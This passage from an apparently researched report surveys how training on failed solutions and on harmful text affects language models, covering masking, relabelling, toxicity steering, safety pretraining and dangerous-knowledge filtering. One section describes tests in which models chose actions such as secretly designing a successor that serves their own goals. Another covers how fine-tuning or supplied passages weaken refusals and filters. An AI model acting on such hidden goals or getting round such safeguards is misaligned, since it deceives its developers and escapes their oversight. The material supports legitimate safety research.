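| Mathematics, correct | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, wrong | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Mathematics, both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU, correct | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU, wrong | 54.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
| MMLU, both | 50.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Training on wrong mathematics solutions improved mathematics as much as training on correct ones, and it improved general reasoning by 10 to 15 points more in all five models. When trained on MMLU instead, the 7B model did better at general reasoning after correct solutions and better at mathematics after wrong ones. The 14B and 32B models did not show this advantage in mathematics.

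A wrong solution can contain a lot of sound reasoning. In one training example, a graph shows how far Sam has driven by each hour of the morning. The solution gets the graph's scale wrong, which doubles the distance and gives an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The method, arithmetic and attempts at checking are otherwise fine.

Tian and colleagues attribute the better transfer to variety, since there are more ways to fail than to succeed. The training loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions, which they take as a sign that the models were not just memorising a few solution patterns. Models trained on wrong solutions also had higher entropy and used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often. They then designed a training rule that gives extra weight to any solution, correct or not, whose loss has barely fallen since the previous pass through the data. With both sets of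 mathematics solutions, this rule raised the 7B model's three averages to 55.2%, 67.3% and 55.9%.

### Simpler explanations

Many of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been right. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (71%) under "evaluation system", the category for cases where the reference answer is wrong or the automatic check fails to read a correct answer. Only 23% of the wrong MMLU solutions fell into that category, and nearly half contained logical errors. So the large benefit outside the training domain came from the set with fewer real errors, which is hard to explain if the errors caused the benefit.

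The form of the answers may matter too. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that could be scored. Training on correct mathematics solutions then lowered its score on MMLU from 66.5% to 42.0%, while training on wrong ones lowered it only to 62.1%. A model is unlikely to forget that much general knowledge from a few thousand mathematics solutions, but it might stop answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format. Solutions that the automatic check couldn't read probably had more varied answers, which may have made this less likely. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

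Wrong solutions also tend to come from harder problems, and Tian and colleagues don't describe matching the problems in the two sets. The solutions could also differ in length, although they removed those longer than 8,192 tokens. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds that Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the training solutions, tends to write more when it gets the answer wrong. The slower fall in training loss isn't unique to wrong answers either. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares solutions from two teacher models and reports that training on the set with the lower training loss led to worse generalisation.

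A much smaller experiment, in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), tested difficulty and length directly. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 50 long solutions, either all correct or all wrong, by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. On 256 competition problems, the version trained on correct solutions was right 19.3% of the time, and the version trained on wrong ones was right 21.2% of the time. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, both scored 33.6%.

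The difficulty of the problems made little difference. Training on correct solutions to problems that QwQ usually failed gave 19.4% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for problems it usually solved. Longer solutions helped somewhat, raising accuracy from 19.7% at an average of 2,400 tokens to 23.3% at 6,000, but the wrong solutions in the main comparison were slightly shorter than the correct ones. Who wrote the solutions mattered far more. Fifty correct solutions by experienced competitors, who had described their thinking in detail, gave at most 5.5%.

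Du and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their checks don't settle why Tian and colleagues' models did better in other fields. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies transfer in the other direction, from science questions to mathematics, and finds similar gains from training on correct and wrong solutions. The most common result is therefore that wrong solutions by a capable model are about as useful as correct ones.

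### When unlabelled errors do harm

Even that depends on the task. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions written by people or by Gemma-2-27B. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. In Countdown, which has no human solutions, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number. The table gives each model's best accuracy during training, in per cent.

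| Test and model | Written by people | Model-written, correct | Model-written, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | | 38 | 21 |

On school-level word problems, training on wrong solutions worked as well as training on correct ones. On Countdown it worked much worse, probably because one bad operation makes the whole sequence miss the target. The final answer was also a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with correct answers and ten with wrong answers, all by Gemma-2-27B. Four of those with correct answers had fundamental flaws, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor ones.

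They then asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with MATH solutions that reached the correct answer. After training, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 23% with no flawed solutions in the data, 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half and 8% when they made up all of it. The model had scored 12% before any training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

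Training on failed attempts can also make later training less effective. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on solutions using a range of problem-solving approaches before reinforcement learning. When those solutions ended in wrong answers, the models scored lower on all six benchmarks than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. Because the models had generated the solutions themselves, the data contained little new to offset the errors, unlike a stronger model's failures.

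The training text doesn't always have to come from a stronger model, though. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) trained several models on 3,000 failed runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo at WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. One of them, GPT-4o, is much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its success rate still rose from 13.7% to 18.0%. It presumably learned from the failed runs how the websites work and how to format its actions, which are the same in failed and successful runs.

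When failed attempts aren't marked as failures, the solver learns whatever is common in them. Much of that may be useful, such as how to set out a problem, check a result or operate a tool. But the solver also becomes more likely to make the same errors, and it gets no information about which steps were wrong.

### Labelling whole attempts

Labelling each attempt should let the solver distinguish successes from failures. Renxi Wang and colleagues proposed this for language model agents in 2024, and some developers tag harmful pretraining text similarly. During training, the solver learns to imitate successes after a "good" label and failures after a "bad" one. When it is used after training, it always gets the "good" label.

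With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on labelled successes and failures can't do better than filtering out the failures, because the solver would imitate exactly the same successes when given the "good" label. Labelled failures can therefore help only indirectly. For example, when successes are scarce, failures might teach the solver something about the task that also improves its attempts under the "good" label.

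Ding's results suggest that a label alone helps little. Placing the words "the following attempt failed" before each failed run improved results by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points compared with leaving the runs unlabelled, across four models on two benchmarks. Training on successes alone was better in every case. This is a weak test, because the runs in this comparison all appear to have been failures, which would leave the model no successes to imitate when the label is absent. Results with robots are mixed. Labels on whole runs lowered Xie and colleagues' success rates, but labels on individual movements were part of the method that worked for Amin and colleagues.

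### Masking the harmful steps

A label on each step allows the solver to imitate only the good parts of a failed run. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, did this with agents that repair software. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each failed run and marked the steps that set the agent back, such as introducing a bug. The training loss for a run is then

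−Σ_t w_t log π(step t | everything before it),

where w_t is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. The harmful step stays in the text, so the solver sees it when it learns to predict the next step, but no training step makes the harmful step itself more probable. Nor does any step lower its probability, as a penalty would. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a shorter account of the same work, explains why the researchers didn't simply delete the harmful steps. Deletion would create runs that never happened, and it would remove the chance to learn how an agent recovers from a mistake.

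Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful runs, 5,000 failed ones, or both. The table shows the share of issues each version resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects.

| Training runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures | 28.5% |
| Failures, with harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
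| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes, and failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in successes too | 29.4% |

Training on failures alone produced most of the improvement, much as it did in Ding's experiment. Adding failures to the successes lowered the result without masking but raised it with masking. The 3.7-point gain from masking is fairly convincing, since both versions used the same runs. The 1.3-point gain over successes alone is less certain, because two models trained the same way differed by 1.1 points on average.

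Masking helped even though the critic was unreliable. On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These false alarms may explain why also masking flagged steps in successful runs did damage, since a flagged step is more likely to be good if the run succeeded.

Masking can also be useful in good runs if the steps to mask are identified more reliably. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a method that masks an agent's step when the terminal responds with an error message, unless the error came from reproducing a bug or running tests, so no model has to judge the step. This improved performance by more than two points.

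### Errors followed by corrections

Training text can also show how to repair an error. The pupil's booklet from the beginning of this report might contain the line 3x − 2 = 12, followed by the correction "No, the 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x − 6 = 12." Next-token training on the whole passage still teaches the solver to write the error, but also to correct it. If the developer masks the error, training directly teaches only the correction.

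In 2024 Tian Ye and colleagues tested this in pretraining, using artificial grade-school mathematics problems. Models trained on solutions containing errors and immediate corrections reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. This fits Tsui's observation that models trained on data with few corrections seldom correct themselves.

But inserting mistakes into finished solutions is not enough. Du and colleagues had an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, merge a wrong attempt and a correct solution into a single text that included the mistake and its correction. Training on 4,953 of these texts gave 11.1% on the competition problems, compared with 11.5% for the unedited solutions and 19.3% for fifty solutions by QwQ. Du and colleagues concluded that the added corrections were superficial. They also found that removing the ten most common phrases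 such as "but wait" from QwQ's solutions hardly changed the result, so the phrases themselves matter little.

Corrections are likely to be more relevant when they start from the solver's own mistakes, as they do in DAgger and *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the solver writes an attempt, and at each step a teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token. The solver learns to match those probabilities rather than copy its own words. *ReNIO* (2026) reports that training only on failed attempts consistently beat training only on successful ones on mathematics benchmarks. The models trained on failed attempts wrote longer answers with more signs of checking and revision. Although the attempts aren't labelled as failures, the teacher's probabilities can steer the solver away from an error at the point where it occurs.

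### Giving a failed run a different goal

Some failed attempts succeed at a different task. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a supplier below a certain price. The agent compares seven suppliers, but the best offer is slightly too expensive. The run fails, but it would be a good response to a request to compare the seven suppliers. *Hindsight relabelling* replaces the original goal with one that the run achieved. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it to reinforcement learning in 2017 under the name "hindsight experience replay".

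For language model agents, the new goal has to be a sensible written request. In Ding's method, one model lists what a failed run achieved and writes a request that the run would satisfy. A model from a different family then checks that the run does satisfy it. The system discards runs with serious faults, such as invented observations. It accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failed WebArena runs, and human annotators judged 97% of a sample to be valid. Relabelling all 3,000 cost about three dollars.

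The table shows the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 WebArena tasks that were not in the training data.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs, unlabelled | 13.9% |
| Failed runs, labelled as failures | 14.5% |
| Successful runs | 17.8% |
| With failed runs given random requests | 20.4% |
| With relabelled runs, by imitation alone | 24.0% |
| With relabelled runs and a preference term | 26.5% |

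The preference term uses DPO to favour a run paired with its new goal over the same run paired with its original goal. It is the only part of the method that treats the run as a failure, and it accounts for 2.5 points. The rest is positive-only training, because each relabelled run is a correct example of how to achieve its new goal.

Part of the gain may come from having more data, since there were only 500 successful runs. Even random requests raised the success rate above that from training on successful runs alone. Relabelling also needs failures that achieved something. It added about 11 points for incomplete runs, but only 2 for runs that ended in a tool error. Relabelling suits formal mathematics well, because a failed proof of one theorem may contain a complete proof of another statement. Chandra and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted such proofs and used them for training.

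### Failures in the prompt

An agent can also use a failure without any change to its weights if the prompt includes the failed attempt or a lesson drawn from it. Showing a wrong solution next to a right one does not reliably help. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one right and one wrong example and told it to avoid the mistakes in the wrong one. Compared with showing two right examples of similar problems, this did equally well on three of the seven reasoning datasets tested and worse on the other four, by up to 4.2 points.

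Liang and colleagues got better results by using the wrong example only to search for a right one. They looked up a similar problem that the model had previously failed. Instead of showing the model that failed attempt, they showed it a correct solution to a problem resembling the failed one, along with another correct example. This worked better than showing two ordinary correct examples on six of the seven datasets.

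Other systems store written lessons. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has an agent describe what went wrong and puts the description into the prompt for its next try. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares this with storing the lesson in weights. After a failure, the paper's agent writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead and trains a small adapter on them. It keeps the adapter in a library and loads it when a similar task comes up.

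On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, the agent initially succeeded 38.8% of the time. Adapters raised this to 55.8%, which was 10.3 points better than putting the reflections into the prompt. Trying three times without either solved 49.7% of the tasks at least once, so reflections in the prompt apparently helped less than plain repetition. Because the adapter method also includes retries, its lead of about six points over three tries is a fairer measure of the adapters' value than the full 17 points. Lessons from easy GAIA tasks improved success on harder ones by 10.5 points, but loading an adapter meant for a different kind of task made the agent worse than using none. Kansal and colleagues also found that the full records of all the failures would have filled the model's context window more than ten times over.

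A record of a failure can even make an agent more likely to repeat it. When an agent makes a faulty call to a tool, the surrounding software normally adds the call and the error message to the prompt and lets the agent continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four calls to choose from, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

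To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The rise in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

log p(after error) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral reply) − log p(before)] + [log p(after error) − log p(after neutral reply)].

The first bracket measures the effect of having the failed call in the prompt, and the second measures what the error message adds. For the largest model, the total rise was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from the call and 2.2 from the error message. Across the models, the call accounted for 83% of the rise. The correct call shares most of its wording with the failed one, so it also became more probable, but by much less.

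Telling the model not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference. Deleting the failure from the prompt made exact repetition 2.6 times as frequent, because it returned the model to the situation in which it had made the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong was the best change to the prompt, and removed 76% of the effect. The software can also block the exact call while the model is writing.

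Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so they were not mistakes the models had made themselves. That partly explains why the failing calls had such low probability at the start. The effect was milder in the larger model of each family, and we can't tell from these results whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger. Xie and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that a much larger model can benefit from being told why an attempt failed.

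## Whether a model must read harmful text to avoid it

Developers often remove abusive and dangerous text from pretraining data, because a model that has read less abuse should write less of it. But such a model may be worse at recognising abuse or requests it should refuse. Researchers have tested this by pretraining models on different amounts and kinds of harmful text.

### Toxic text and steering

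Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained several copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained every copy on the same 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. For some copies, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. These posts made up as much as 25% of the training data, and nothing in the data marked them as bad.

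Li and colleagues expected the posts to make toxicity easier to remove later. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If moving the model's internal state 1 unit away from toxicity also moved it 0.8 units along the direction for a useful concept, suppressing toxicity would do a lot of damage. With an overlap of 0.3, it would do much less. In a tiny network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others when Li and colleagues gave the network more examples of it.

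Olmo-1B showed a similar but small effect. Simple classifiers trained to tell toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate on average when a quarter of the pretraining data came from 4chan, and those using a few parts of the model became especially accurate.

Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 such parts away from toxicity as the models wrote. The table shows an automatic scorer's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from two datasets. The last column shows how badly each model predicts ordinary text, which reveals any damage from the steering.

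| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model pretrained on toxic data was more toxic than the one pretrained without it, but with weak steering it was less toxic. With stronger steering, the result depends on the test. The models in the last two rows have about the same prediction loss, but the one trained on toxic text did much better on Toxigen and slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. Li and colleagues had also used Toxigen to find where the models represent toxicity, which may have improved the results on that test.

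The DPO results more consistently supported including toxic text in pretraining. After DPO, the toxicity score on Real Toxicity Prompts was 29.7 with clean pretraining data, 13.0 with 10% toxic text and 16.0 with 20%. The toxic text helped much less with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose at higher shares, but stayed below that of the steered model pretrained on clean data. The best share could easily differ for a larger model or another kind of harmful text.

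In these experiments, unmarked toxic text made a model worse until a later stage marked toxicity as something to avoid. Steering did this with labelled examples, and DPO did it with preferences. Developers can instead label each passage as toxic or harmless during pretraining, much as some do with failed reasoning attempts. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the Toxigen score to 19.0 but left the other score at 30.1.

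### Filtering, rewriting and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the harmful text instead of adding more of it. They scored each piece of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the harmful pieces. Moderately harmful text became explanations that put the subject in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst text became articles that draw a moral lesson, or conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.

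A rewritten version leaves no harmful text to imitate, unlike a warning placed before the harmful text. The models also learned the refusals by imitation, which avoids the displacement that DPO caused in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on these texts, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nearly all the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests the model complied with) after that training.

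| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | 8.4% |

Filtering alone gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns, but keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of other information, which could also explain the result. The improvement from rewriting is stronger evidence that a model benefits from reading about harmful subjects if the text treats them responsibly.

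The *harmfulness tag* is a special token that Maini and colleagues inserted at random at 5% of positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. The model still learns to write the tagged text, but it also learns to predict the tag, which can serve as a built-in check for harmful text. If an ideal predictor assigned a 100% probability to a passage being harmful, it would give the tag a probability of about 5% at the next position. If it assigned a 10% probability, it would give the tag about 0.5%.

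A decoding method called *SafeBeam* uses these predictions. It extends several possible continuations of a response and discards the half most likely to be followed by a tag. From the rest, it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The tag therefore affects which text the user sees, even though training includes no penalty.

In the table, attack success fell by 30.4 points, 11.6 from the tags and 18.8 from the changes to the text. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of training on tags from the effect of steering with them. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, attack success was about 30%. But that model had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the gap between 30% and 8% overstates the value of introducing tags early.

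*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, suggests that steering matters a good deal. The researchers introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Introducing them at the start generally gave the safest models when SafeBeam was used, but with ordinary sampling the safest models were usually those that had first trained on safe text alone for 20% or 60% of pretraining. Early tags also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity.

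The base models trained only on safe text throughout were again the least safe with ordinary sampling. This result comes from the same kind of model and data as the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Text about AI systems

Pretraining data also includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

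Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, such as designing a successor that serves its developers' goals or one that secretly serves its own. Tice and colleagues had generated documents about the situations in some questions but not others. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any later training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
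|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the fairer test, because the documents for the other questions described the same dilemmas those questions did. In that column, filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

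The good examples often described an AI system considering the harmful action and explained why it chose the other one. They count as positive examples, but they also contain the near miss and the reason for rejecting it. The filtered model had been trained on little text about such dilemmas, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it therefore didn't learn what makes the harmful action wrong.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. Even the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose it less often than the ordinary one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that exposure can make unwanted behaviour easier to remove later.

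Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. The main weakness is that the test has models choose between two written options, which may not predict what they do when they can act. The later training also contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it may have been a weak test of whether the effect lasts.

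In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the influence of such documents can be fragile. They tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on a fictional job, choosing ships for trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs more. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

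Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model's answers about the charter were about as accurate and supportive as before. Training on the documents also taught rules only weakly when the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate them. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents.

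These experiments concern competing motives in an invented setting, so they don't directly test whether a model should read harmful text. But they make it less likely that good pretraining examples alone would withstand bad examples later. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that some effects of this kind survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

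### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is much stronger when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biological subjects with possible military or terrorist uses before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged documents containing listed terms and, in one version of the filter, used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing time.

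On multiple-choice questions about such biology, chosen so that models could not easily guess the answers, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 33.9% with the milder filter. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 45.7% to 44.7%.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. Filtering held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This durability matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false text about the removed subjects, but it gave no clear benefit beyond filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

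Filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. *Circuit breaking*, which trains a model on examples labelled as harmful to disrupt its internal processing of them, protected against this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

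Experiments at Anthropic also support the basic result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this reduced medical ability as much as ordinary training with 1/7,000 of the computing power would. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective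 as the models grew.

### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general behavioural tendencies. A technical fact appears in few documents and is hard to work out from other text, so a model that has never read it will usually get it wrong, which is what the developer wants. Toxic language needs no special information, so a model that has never seen an insult can still put one together from ordinary words. Similarly, a model that has learned to be helpful may also help with requests it should decline.

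They tested this idea on Maini and colleagues' models. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the one trained on unfiltered data, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models were small, but their results differed from the biology results as the distinction predicts.

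A model can lack dangerous knowledge and still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from a model's training data, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

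Their explanation is that refusing a whole subject only requires a model to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic remarks use familiar words. As evidence, classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as before filtering, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore be able to refuse all questions about dangerous biology, but struggle to answer only the legitimate ones.

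The distinction doesn't resolve every conflict. Removing discussion of AI from the training data made Tice and colleagues' base model choose fewer bad actions, even though choosing actions is a matter of conduct. The stage of training probably matters too, because this result was measured before any later training had marked bad behaviour as something to avoid.

An agent that can search the web may find facts that a filter removed from its training data, so it still has to recognise when it shouldn't use them. Tice and colleagues suggest a combination of adding examples of good conduct, rewriting accounts of bad conduct to give them context, and removing selected harmful material.

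### What AI companies do

Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but few describe it in detail. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributes to competition and copyright concerns.

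*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining filtering with later safety training. The developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, then trained a separate copy of the model on safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. They plan more specific filters for individual harms. Where the report describes safety training, it doesn't compare this approach with leaving the harmful text in.

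It is therefore uncertain how far the experiments apply to deployed systems. The studies that varied toxic text or AI stories in pretraining used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models may learn to recognise harmful conduct from much less text, and may be better at working out missing facts. On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien warns that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

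A developer may also want to give only trusted users access to dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has described an experimental method called GRAM, which confines such knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can switch off. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its most advanced systems. It also notes that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.
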